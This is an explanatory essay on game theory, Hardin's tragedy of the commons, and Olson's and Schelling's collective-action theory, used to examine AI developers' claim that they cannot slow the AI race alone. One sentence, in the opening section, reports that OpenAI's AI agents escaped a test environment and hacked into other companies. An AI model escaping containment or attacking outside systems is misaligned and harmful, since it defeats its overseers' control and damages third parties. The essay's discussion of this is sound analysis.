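# Tragedy of the commons, collective action and multipolar traps as accounts of AI races

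## Games, shared resources and the meaning of an AI race

In 2026, leaders and employees of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems said publicly that the technology might soon advance faster than anyone could control it, and that no company could realistically slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,171 employees attributed this difficulty to "intense competitive pressure" on each company and each country. Fortune (2026) reported experts' explanation that a company that slowed by itself would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. An Axios headline described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

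This reasoning predates its application to AI. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to provide things that every member wants, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herdsmen who share an open pasture will ruin it. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling showed that such outcomes depend on how many people hold back. In 2014 the essayist Scott Alexander collected many such cases under the name "multipolar traps", and AI was among his worries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades documenting groups that shared a resource without ruining it, but her work has featured much less in arguments about AI.

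If the developers' claim is true, a company that continues despite its own warnings is not necessarily a hypocrite, appeals to its conscience will achieve little, and any remedy has to cover all the competitors at once. If it is false, it gives companies an excuse to skip precautions they could take now. Many people suspected that it was such an excuse. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called in June for a way to pause development worldwide, critics in the industry and the White House saw a strategy for slowing rivals under cover of safety, according to Philstar (2026). In September David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), everyone would know that this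 was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The words "cannot slow alone" also cover two different claims. The first is that a company that slows loses customers, money and influence. The second is that slowing would be futile: even if the company could bear the loss, the danger would remain because its rivals would carry on. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark relied on the second claim in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, since it would change who the front-runner is and little else. The first claim has exceptions. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026, Axios reported, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company would "unilaterally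 withhold further scaling as needed", though he thought broader interventions were necessary too. So "cannot" has to mean something weaker, roughly that a company cannot slow by much, or for long, without losing a position it is unwilling to lose.

### Three games

Game theory provides a way to state such claims exactly. A game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of moves from which no player could gain by changing their move while the others keep theirs. This makes the outcome stable, but not necessarily good for anyone.

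The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a simpler one about caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, and she would prefer his. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to give their cap away or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. In every cell below, Bill's payoff comes first.

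| Prisoner's dilemma | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill does better by keeping his cap, whatever Rose does. If Rose gives hers, keeping brings him 3 (he has both caps) and giving brings 2. If she keeps hers, keeping brings him 1 and giving brings 0. Game theorists say that keeping strictly dominates giving, and the same holds for Rose. Both therefore keep their caps, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and both end up worse off than if they had swapped. This happens whenever the temptation to take without giving (3) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (2), which exceeds the punishment for mutual refusal (1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for giving alone (0). Trust does not help, because Bill would still do better to keep his cap even if Rose could prove that she was about to hand hers over. A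 fine of more than 1 for keeping would change the payoffs enough to make giving the better choice.

All of this applies to a game played once. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the two sometimes cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash saw a draft and pointed out that this did not contradict the analysis of a single round.

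In a stag hunt, the difficulty is that neither player can be sure the other will cooperate. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and each one's share is worth 3. Either can catch a hare alone, which is worth 2. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
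| **Hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each hunter's best move is to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria in which the players choose definite moves, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. Both hunters prefer the stag, and neither gains by deserting a partner who is hunting it. But a hare is safe, worth 2 whatever the other hunter does. If a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than the hare only when *p* is above two thirds. A hunter who thinks the odds are even should therefore take the hare. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, gives a more familiar example of the stag hunt in group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes.

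Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Social Dilemmas* gives a gentler version. A parent asked to help with refreshments for a school party would most like somebody else to do the work. Failing that, the parent would rather share it, but would do all of it rather than let the party fail. The payoffs for two such parents are as follows.

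| Chicken | Other helps | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Stays out** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, each parent should do the opposite of what the other will do. There are two equilibria in which neither parent randomizes. In each, one parent does all the work, and each parent prefers the one in which the other works. A parent who has visibly made other plans for the day can therefore get the outcome they prefer, because the remaining parent's best reply is to do everything. For a parent who can only guess, staying out is better when the chance that the other will help is above one half. That threshold rises as the shared failure gets worse. If a failed party is worth −10 instead of 0, a parent should stay out only if the chance that the other will help is above eleven twelfths.

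In these terms, "we cannot afford to slow alone" means that a lone cooperator does worse than if nobody had cooperated. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma (0 against 1) and in the stag hunt (0 against 2), but false in chicken, where a lone cooperator gets 1 and mutual defection brings 0. The claim therefore does not settle whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, as the Axios headline had it, or a stag hunt, and the two call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, players need only reliable proof that the others are cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same proof does not remove the temptation to defect, and in chicken it gives a player a reason to defect. Which payoffs AI developers really have is a separate and harder question.

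### Four kinds of goods

Economists use games to describe choices, and they also classify the goods at stake by how hard it is to keep people from enjoying them (excludability) and whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry). These two properties give four types of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a subscription film library |
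| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a sea fishery | Public good: national defence |

Excludability and rivalry are matters of degree, and technology can change a good's category. A television broadcast that anyone with an aerial can watch is a public good, but it becomes a club good if the station encrypts it.

Individual and common interests conflict most readily in the bottom row. People take too much from a common-pool resource because each person keeps everything they take but bears only part of the depletion. They contribute too little to a public good because they will enjoy it whether or not they contribute. Enjoying a good while leaving others to provide it is called free riding.

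Economists study free riding with the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a prisoner's dilemma for many players. In a game with ten players, each might start with 10 coins and choose how many to put into a pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, whether or not they gave. Each player ends with 30 coins if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if no one gives. But each coin put in returns only 0.3 of a coin to the person who gave it, so each player does better by giving nothing. If nine players give everything and one gives nothing, the nine end with 27 coins each and the other ends with 37.

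But the same type of good can produce different games. Suppose a public good needs a fixed number of contributors and further ones add nothing, as when a candidate needs a certain number of votes. A person who knows that the group is exactly one short should contribute if the good is worth more to them than what they give up, so refusing is no longer a dominant strategy. When the threshold is small, this becomes the volunteer's dilemma, in which each person, like the two parents, hopes that somebody else will step forward.

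A further distinction, which the word "commons" tends to blur, is between open access and common property. Under open access, anyone may use a resource and no rules limit how much they take. Under common property, a group owns the resource, can keep outsiders away and sets rules for its members. For example, a lake is open access if any boat may fish it, and common property if it belongs to a village that admits only its own boats and closes the fishing in the spawning season. The fish are a common-pool resource under both regimes, because keeping people out takes effort and a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest. A state or a private owner could also run the lake. Hardin's pasture was "open to all", so whatever his story proves about open access does not automatically apply to common property.

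### Who is racing, and for what

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. At the end of 2026, the main ones are American. Berkowitz listed the four biggest labs as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). It is less clear which other companies belong in the group. Senior staff of Meta and the smaller firm Thinking Machines also signed the July statement as employees of frontier companies. Chinese developers were narrowing the gap with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

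An AI race is a competition among companies or states to build more capable AI first, in which the competitors think that caution weakens their position. For companies, position means revenue, commercial lead and a say in how the technology turns out. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had originally planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the technology's effects. The prospect of automated AI research makes a lead more important, because a company whose AI systems help build their successors may be able to extend its lead.

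States treat their position in the AI race as a matter of security. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Competition between states also limits what companies could agree among themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as American firms' lead over Chinese ones. If they slowed further, he argued, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

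Competition between developers need not be a race in this sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei contrasted a commercial "race to the bottom" with a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and caution wins them staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he conceded that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

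Because the definition depends on what competitors think, a race can arise from a mistaken belief about rivals as well as from a real penalty for caution. Shaya Zarkesh, who used to lead Anthropic's research infrastructure team, criticized Anthropic along these lines in an open letter of December 2026. According to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Zarkesh argued that Anthropic feels it must lead because it trusts no other lab to take the right precautions, and that this conviction has sped up the race and made cooperation harder.

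## Hardin's tragedy of the commons, its corrections and its politics

Garrett Hardin first presented his argument about the pasture in a talk in June 1968, and *Science* published it at half the length that December. *Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) begins with an arms race. It quotes two experts on nuclear war, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who thought that the great powers were gaining military strength but losing security, and that relying on science alone would make this worse. They judged that the dilemma had "no technical solution". Hardin believed the same of population growth, and he used the pasture to explain why.

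Any herdsman may graze cattle on the common pasture, and each asks what he would gain from one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. The overgrazing harms all the herdsmen, so his share of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. The others do the same, and each is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit".

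### When the pasture is ruined

Suppose an extra animal earns its owner *g* and does damage *D*, which *n* herdsmen bear equally. The owner gains overall if *g* is greater than *D*/*n*, and the group loses if *D* is greater than *g*, so individual and common interests conflict when *D* is between *g* and *n* times *g*. If there are ten herdsmen and an animal earns 1 but does damage of 3, its owner bears only 0.3 of that 3. He adds the animal, and the group is 2 worse off. With Hardin's own figures, a gain of nearly 1 and total damage of 1, the group would roughly break even, so the tragedy occurs only if the damage outgrows the gain as the pasture fills.

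An invented example shows how this happens. Let each animal earn 100 coins a year, less one coin for every animal on the pasture. Fifty animals then earn 50 coins each, or 2,500 in all, which is the most the pasture can yield. Ten herdsmen who start with five animals each face these incomes:

| Animals per herdsman | Coins per animal | Income of each herdsman | Income of one who alone adds another |
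|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 294 |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 273 |
| 7 | 30 | 210 | 232 |
| 8 | 20 | 160 | 171 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

A herdsman who adds a sixth animal gains 44 coins, while the other nine lose 5 each, or 45 in total. The gain from adding another animal shrinks as the herds grow, but it disappears only when everyone has nine animals and the group's income has fallen from 2,500 coins to 900. The ten herdsmen stop there, so they do not increase their herds "without limit", as Hardin put it, but they still lose almost two thirds of what the pasture could earn.

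Income from the pasture collapses completely only if newcomers can join. A newcomer has no other animals there to grow thinner, so bringing one is worthwhile as long as it earns anything. Outsiders keep arriving until there are 99 animals, which earn 99 coins in total. Two herdsmen who could keep newcomers out would stop at 66 animals and lose only about a tenth of the possible income. These figures cover a single year, and the losses would mount if overgrazing also killed the grass.

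### Population growth and "mutual coercion"

According to the essay's subtitle, the population problem "requires a fundamental extension in morality". Hardin called the freedom to breed "intolerable" and rejected the United Nations' position that families alone should decide how many children to have. In the historian Fabien Locher's reading, the cattle also stand for the herdsmen's children. According to Locher's *Cold War Pastures* (2013), Hardin also counted the welfare state as a commons, because it gave larger families more support and spread the cost over everyone.

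Hardin was joining an existing debate about population. In November 1967 the demographer Kingsley Davis had defended coercive measures to stabilise population, also in *Science*, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. Locher describes how the famine of 1966 and 1967 in the Indian state of Bihar raised doubts about the development model that the West recommended to India, while Communist China offered an alternative.

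Hardin did not believe voluntary restraint would work. People who heeded an appeal to limit their families would have fewer children than people who ignored it, so over generations, he argued, conscience would die out. He assumed, as this argument requires, that parents pass the disposition on to their children. The argument that less cautious AI companies will displace cautious ones has a similar structure, with market share in place of births. In a later encyclopedia entry, published online by Econlib, Hardin described a process that needs no heredity. One selfish user gains an advantage over the "angels", some of whom see that they are losing out and become selfish too.

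Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) recalled that he added the phrase very late, after reading the talk to family and friends on the way to the meeting. He illustrated it with bank robbery. A person might like to rob banks but does not want others to, and so supports a law that binds everyone. The fine that made Bill and Rose exchange caps works the same way. For natural resources, Hardin accepted either private property or government control.

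Hardin's proposals for population were harsher and less mutual. Locher reports that he favoured tradable permits to have children in the United States and authoritarian state policies in countries such as India and China. It is hard to see how coercion under those authoritarian policies could be mutually agreed. The essay's remedy is also in tension with its story, because people who can agree to coerce one another can talk and make rules, and the herdsmen do neither.

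### From Lloyd's lecture to the Cold War

Hardin took the pasture example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who lectured on population in 1833. Lloyd had asked why cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and why the land was so much barer than the enclosed fields beside it. Banner writes in *The Banality of the Commons* that by Lloyd's time people had known for centuries that people who own a resource in common overuse it, and writers were already applying this idea to overpopulation.

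Lloyd's explanation differed from Hardin's in that Lloyd's peasant does not notice what he is doing, as Locher explains. When he adds an animal to a crowded common, each of his other animals becomes imperceptibly smaller, as it does when a neighbour adds one. Lloyd thought the same about families. A labourer might sensibly have another child, who could soon earn wages, without noticing the tiny effect on everyone else's standard of living. Lloyd recommended private property because an owner would see the consequences of his decisions.

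Hardin's herdsman knows what he is doing, a change Locher traces to game theory. The field had flourished during the Second World War and the Cold War as a way of reasoning about calculating opponents. Hardin belonged to a society that promoted such methods in the social sciences, and he drew on the founders of game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1963 he had also used cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, to describe famine, disease and war as feedbacks that hold a population in check.

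Because of this change, better information might save Lloyd's common but would do nothing for Hardin's. In this respect, the AI developers who warned publicly in 2026 about the dangers of their own race are closer to Hardin's herdsmen than to Lloyd's peasants.

Economists had reached much the same result before Hardin. In 1954 H. Scott Gordon published a mathematical model of a fishery in which boats compete until the income from the fishing ground disappears. Locher concluded from Hardin's papers that Hardin had not borrowed from Gordon. Hardin read Gordon's article only after 1968, when economists pointed it out to him, and thought it less profound than his own.

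### What the story leaves out

Hardin said his pasture was open to all, but he drew conclusions about commons in general. In the invented example, open access reduces the group's income from 900 coins to 99. Hardin's story also depends on several conditions he did not state.

Hardin's herdsmen never talk to one another. In a passage quoted in Think Like Commoner's *The Tyranny of the “Tragedy” Myth*, the scholar Lewis Hyde criticized both Hardin and Lloyd for imagining people who could not make decisions together. Talking would not by itself remove the temptation to add another animal, but the herdsmen cannot agree on a limit without it.

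The herdsmen also have no rules. If the ten limited each member to five animals and collected a fine of 45 coins for every extra one, nobody would add a sixth, because it brings its owner only 44 coins. They would have to detect extra animals and collect the fines, which takes effort, but the story gives no reason to think they couldn't.

Finally, each herdsman keeps everything his animals earn and cares about nothing else. If the ten pooled their income and divided it equally, a sixth animal would reduce the total from 2,500 coins to 2,499, and its owner would lose a tenth of a coin. But pooling would tempt herdsmen to neglect their cattle, since one who did so would still receive a full share. Hardin discussed this problem in the Econlib entry, using the example of the Hutterites, a religious community whose members share according to need. He wrote that shame keeps people contributing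 in colonies of fewer than about 150, but that in larger colonies they begin to give less and demand more.

English commons did not meet Hardin's conditions. *No Tragedy on the Commons* (Buck, 1985) explains that only people who had inherited or received a right could use the medieval common. Buck blamed its decline on land reforms, the industrial revolution and widespread abuse of the rules, and judged that the system had "succeeded in its time". The abuse shows that the rules could fail, but also that the commons had rules. A chapter published by the National Academies makes the same correction, describing the medieval common fields as a set of sustainable practices that lasted for centuries.

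Hardin wrote in 1998 that, judging by his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people felt free to help themselves. In the Econlib entry he acknowledged that stinting, a limit on how many animals each herdsman could graze, had protected some old English pastures.

Hardin gave up less than this might suggest. He maintained that a managed commons was either socialism or private enterprise, and he classed stinting as the "logical equivalent" of socialism. That leaves no separate category for villagers who make and enforce their own rules, as in the cases Ostrom documented. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, point out that in the original essay Hardin confused a scarce resource with the way people govern it, and open access with a commons.

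Some economists also dispute Hardin's diagnosis. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of “The Tragedy of the Commons”*, argues that the problem comes from rights of use that exclude nobody, whereas Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity. On Hardin's account, the remedy is to restrain people, while on Karpoff's the first step is to examine who holds which rights.

### Lifeboats, immigration and eugenics

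Hardin was interested in controlling births before he wrote about the pasture. He thought that intelligence was hereditary and that the least able people had the most children. In a 1950 biology textbook, he supported sterilising people then labelled "feeble minded", which some American states were still doing, and looked for incentives for educated people to have more children. Locher writes that during the 1950s Hardin came to see welfare payments and progressive taxation as a threat to the country's genetic stock. He belonged to the American Eugenics Society and sat on its board from 1971 to 1974.

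In the 1974 essay "Living on a Lifeboat", whose argument also circulated as "Lifeboat Ethics", Hardin compared rich nations to crowded lifeboats that would sink if they took more people aboard. In a passage that Frischmann and colleagues quote, he claimed that an ethic of sharing leads to the tragedy of the commons. He also wanted the United States to stop sending food aid to poor countries, reasoning that their governments would then have to confront population growth. Unlike herders on the open pasture, the lifeboat's occupants can keep others out. Hardin had moved from describing what happens when nobody can be excluded to defending exclusion by those who already have a place.

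Immigration became Hardin's main cause. He held leading positions in the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR), which campaigned to close the borders, and in 1995 it published his book *The Immigration Dilemma*, subtitled *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons*. In 1994 he had signed a *Wall Street Journal* statement on intelligence that discussed average IQ differences between racial and ethnic groups.

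Hardin's critics disagree about how central race was to his thinking. A *Scientific American* article excerpted by Bunk calls him a "virulent nativist" who believed that only racially homogeneous societies could survive, and calls FAIR a hate group. Locher notes that Hardin almost never wrote about race, but thinks his support for the 1994 statement leaves little doubt that he believed in natural inequality. The evidence that he supported eugenics is much more direct, since he argued for it in print from 1950 onwards.

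### Whether the politics discredit the model

One answer is that the argument can be judged separately from Hardin. Gordon's fishery model supports this, because it produced a similar result from a different starting point and included no programme for controlling births. Theுvariety of people who adopted the argument also supports it. Locher found it among members of the Club of Rome, who wanted joint management of the oceans and atmosphere, and among free-market economists, who wanted to privatise natural resources and dropped Hardin's alternative of state control. In 1974 the French left-wing writer André Gorz used it to argue for lower birth rates in poor countries, provided that the West also supported their political emancipation. Because people have used the model to support such different programmes, accepting it does not commit anyone to Hardin's. Even the *Scientific American* article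 says that his politics do not automatically discredit the idea, though it goes on to dispute his history.

The other answer is that Hardin chose premises that would lead to the conclusion he wanted. Science for the People's *Making Metaphors into Models* argues that the model gave "a veneer of scientific validity" to racist and colonial beliefs about human nature. Jacobin's *The “Tragedy of the Commons” Is a Dubious, Right-Wing Concept* (2023) goes further, contending that neither Lloyd nor Hardin really cared about damage to the environment. That is too strong in the case of Hardin, who praised the New Deal's measures against soil erosion in 1950 and later criticised ranchers who pressed for more cattle on federal land.

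The charge about premises is stronger. Herdsmen who cannot talk will never agree on a limit, and if conscience is bred out of the population, persuasion is useless. With agreement and persuasion ruled out, Hardin was left with only private property and government coercion. His readers often missed how much his conclusion depended on these premises. Feeny et al. (1990) found that some people treated the conclusion as a scientific law, and that it had influenced policy on natural resources.

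The two answers are compatible. Hardin's arithmetic is sound for a scarce resource that anyone may use without rules, whatever he hoped to prove with it. His motives are a reason to check whether a particular case meets those conditions. Population growth, the case he cared about most, did not meet them well, because parents bear much of the cost of raising a child. Since 1968 the world's fertility rate has fallen from about five children per woman to a little over two, in most countries without compulsion.

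The same applies to David Sacks's suspicion that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. It is a good reason to examine their claim that they cannot slow down alone, but the claim could still be true.

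## Group size and minimum coalitions in Olson and Schelling

On the hypothetical pasture, two herdsmen who kept newcomers out lost about a tenth of the possible income, while ten lost almost two thirds. Hardin paid little attention to this effect of group size. Olson (1965) had made group size central to his theory in *The Logic of Collective Action*, published three years before Hardin's essay. He was attacking a common assumption in political science that people who share an interest will act together to further it, much as one person pursues a private interest.

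Olson started from firms in a competitive market. They would all get a higher price if they all produced less, but a firm that cuts its own output loses sales and barely moves the price. Lobbying for a tariff presents the same problem. Every firm would gain from a tariff, but one firm's dues hardly affect the campaign, and the firm would benefit from the tariff whether or not it paid. Olson called a benefit that can't be withheld from non-payers a collective good. He doubted that loyalty would be enough to make people contribute, since no major state in modern history had been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, despite the power of patriotism.

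### When one member pays for everyone

Suppose a collective good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, and one member enjoys a fraction *F* of that value. If that member buys the good alone, they gain *FV* and pay *C*, so buying it is worthwhile only if *FV* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, if *F* is greater than *C*/*V*.

Suppose a safety measure costs 30 and is worth 100 to a group of companies, so that *C*/*V* is 0.3. A company with a 40% share of the benefit gains 40, so it will pay the 30 even if nobody else contributes, and it comes out 10 ahead. If three companies share the benefit equally, each gains about 33 and would still find it worthwhile to pay alone. With four equal companies, each gains only 25, so none would pay alone. With twenty, each gains only 5 and none will pay 30, although the measure would leave the group 70 better off.

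Even a member willing to pay for the measure will provide less of it than is best for the group. Suppose the companies can strengthen the measure in steps that cost 30 each, and successive steps are worth 100, 70, 40 and 20 to the group. The group gains from the first three steps. But the company with the 40% share values them at 40, 28 and 16, so it pays for only the first.

The smaller companies then have no reason to add anything. One with a 25% share receives 25 for nothing, while the company that paid keeps only 10. Olson called this "'exploitation' of the great by the small", though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He thought it could help explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the burden in NATO and the United Nations. A large member's threat to provide less unless the small ones contribute is weak, because the large member would suffer most if it carried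 out the threat.

If another company had a 35% share, each would pay if it had to but would rather the other did. This is the same game of chicken as the one between the two parents over the school refreshments. Olson accepted that such a group might end up with nothing because each member waited for another to act, but he doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever.

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member would pay the whole cost rather than go without. In an *intermediate* group, nobody would do that, but the members are few enough to notice whether any one of them contributes. Suppose five equal companies split the cost of the safety measure, each paying 6 for a benefit of 20. If one stops paying, the other four must pay 7.50 each, and they may stop too. A company that foresees this may keep paying or gamble that the others will carry on. He thought that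 theory could not predict which would happen.

In a *latent* group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anybody. If ten thousand people share a cost and one drops out, each of the rest pays about 0.01 per cent more. Nobody reacts, so the person who dropped out loses nothing. This is the kind of group that Olson was sure would fail if left to itself. He added that whether a contribution is noticeable depends partly on what members know, so a group can make contributions more noticeable by publishing them.

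A latent group can still act if it has *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. These work only if they are worth more to that person than a share of the cost. Legally enforced taxes and compulsory union membership are examples. Voluntary associations can reserve some benefits for members, and Olson argued that the political power of many large lobbies was a by-product of such services. Hardin's "mutual coercion" is a negative selective incentive.

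Public trust may be a collective good for AI companies, because a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes "a classic free-rider problem" among frontier developers and suggests that a legal mandate might raise both their profits and public welfare. It finds the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers set up, far behind the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators police one another's safety.

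### Whether larger groups do worse

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups serve their members' interests less well. Each member receives a smaller fraction of the benefit, so the group falls further short of providing the best amount of the shared good. One member, or a few, are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone. The costs of organising also rise with the number of members.

This argument is open to attack because the safety measure example fixed the total value at 100 however many companies there were, so each newcomer reduced what the others received. If the measure is instead worth 40 to every company, whether there are three or three hundred, a single company will pay the cost of 30 in a group of any size. As the group grows, *F* shrinks but *V* grows in proportion, so *FV* stays the same.

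A good has jointness of supply if it costs the same however many people enjoy it. A bridge is the standard example. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, concluded that Olson's argument clearly holds only when the cost rises in proportion to the number who share the good, and that few collective goods are like that. They imagined computer centres where one user in a hundred is willing and able to pay the whole fee for joining an international network. The chance that a centre includes such a person is about 10% with ten users, about 60% with a hundred, and close to 100% with a thousand.

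They also found that a larger group may need fewer contributors, because it contains more people who would give much more than average. If a software package costs $125 and every user would give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If users would give $5 on average but some would give more, the 20 most generous people can buy it in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous can buy it in a group of 10,000.

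Olson called a good *inclusive* if newcomers can share it without taking much from existing members, like a tax cut for an industry, and *exclusive* if what one member gains another loses, like sales at an artificially high price. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used this distinction to show that larger groups provide less of an exclusive good but more of an inclusive one. Provision of the inclusive good rises because people who receive some of the good free have more left to spend, and they spend part of it on the good.

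Suppose each person would give 6 coins to a shared pot if alone, and gives half a coin less for every coin that others give. Two people then give 4 each, three give 3 each and eleven give 1 each, so the total rises from 6 to 8 to 9 to 11. Olson's calculation assumed that people give a full coin less for every coin that others give, which would keep the total from ever rising above 6. Chamberlin disputed only Olson's claim about the amount provided. The gap between that amount and what would be best for the group can still grow with group size. If each of the eleven people has 12 coins, and their satisfaction equals the coins they keep multiplied by the coins in the pot, they would all be best off giving 6 each, which would put 66 coins in the pot instead of 11.

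Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, extended the analysis to groups that compete with one another, as lobbies do. In their model, a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. If each further hour of effort is a greater burden than the last, many people who each do a little can outdo a few who do a lot. If every member of the winning group enjoys the whole prize, this is enough to give larger groups the better chance. If the winners have to divide the prize, larger groups still win more often when the burden rises steeply enough that doubling one's effort more than quadruples it. Each member of a larger group then ends up with less, because the prize is split more ways. Esteban and Ray expected larger groups to have the greatest advantage in campaigns that run on people's time, and expected small, narrow lobbies in campaigns that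 wealthy groups fight with money.

Experiments also count against the common view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) reports public goods games with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, whose results contradicted this view. In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, groups of up to 100 provided a public good much as small groups did, even when one person's contribution had almost no effect. Outside the laboratory, *Group Size and Collective Action* compared 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their own forests, and found that medium-sized villages organised the guarding much better than small or large ones.

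Players in a laboratory risk little, so their generosity is weak evidence of what a company will do with billions of dollars at stake. The theoretical objections are more damaging and leave Olson with a narrower claim, that larger groups do worse when members must divide the benefit or when each new member adds to the cost. His inequality still holds, because it depends on each member's gain and cost, and group size matters only through its effect on those two quantities.

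### Hockey helmets

In his preface, Olson thanked Thomas Schelling as his most helpful critic. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) asked how many members of a group must hold back before they benefit from doing so.

Schelling's title refers to the reaction after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from a hockey stick. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling returned to the puzzle in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. As the Taipei Times (2005) summarised it, players skate without helmets when they are free to choose, yet almost always vote for a rule requiring them when the ballot is secret.

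The players were in different games depending on why they avoided helmets. Some believed that a helmet would make them less effective. If so, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and only an enforced rule would keep helmets on. Others feared ridicule. Their situation was closer to a stag hunt, because they would be content to wear helmets once the rest did. Schelling cared less about whether a situation fits the exact definition of a prisoner's dilemma than about whether people need help only to reach the better outcome or also need something to keep them there. He also noticed that a rule can change what a choice means. For example, a baseball player does not seem timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires.

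Schelling's version of the prisoner's dilemma for many players has four conditions. First, everyone faces the same choice between two actions, with the same payoffs. Second, one action, defecting, is better for each player whatever the others do. Third, each player does better the more of the others cooperate. Fourth, the players who cooperate do better than if nobody had, even though the rest free ride, if and only if there are at least *k* of them. This number *k*, which is greater than one, is the minimum coalition.

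### Seven players

Suppose there are seven players. Each player who cooperates gives up 3 points and gives 1 point to each of the seven, including themselves. If *m* players cooperate, each of them ends with *m* − 3 points and each free rider ends with *m*.

| Number who cooperate | Payoff of each cooperator | Payoff of each free rider | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
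| 2 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 7 | 4 | – | 28 |

A player who cooperates gives up 3 and gets 1 back, so defecting is always better by 2. If everybody defects, everybody gets 0. Three cooperators break even. Four get 1 each, which is more than 0, so the minimum coalition, *k*, is 4.

This is Olson's inequality applied to several members at once. Each act of cooperation costs 3 and is worth 7 to the group, so *C*/*V* is 3/7. A set of players gains by cooperating when its combined share of the benefit exceeds 3/7, and the smallest share that does is 4/7.

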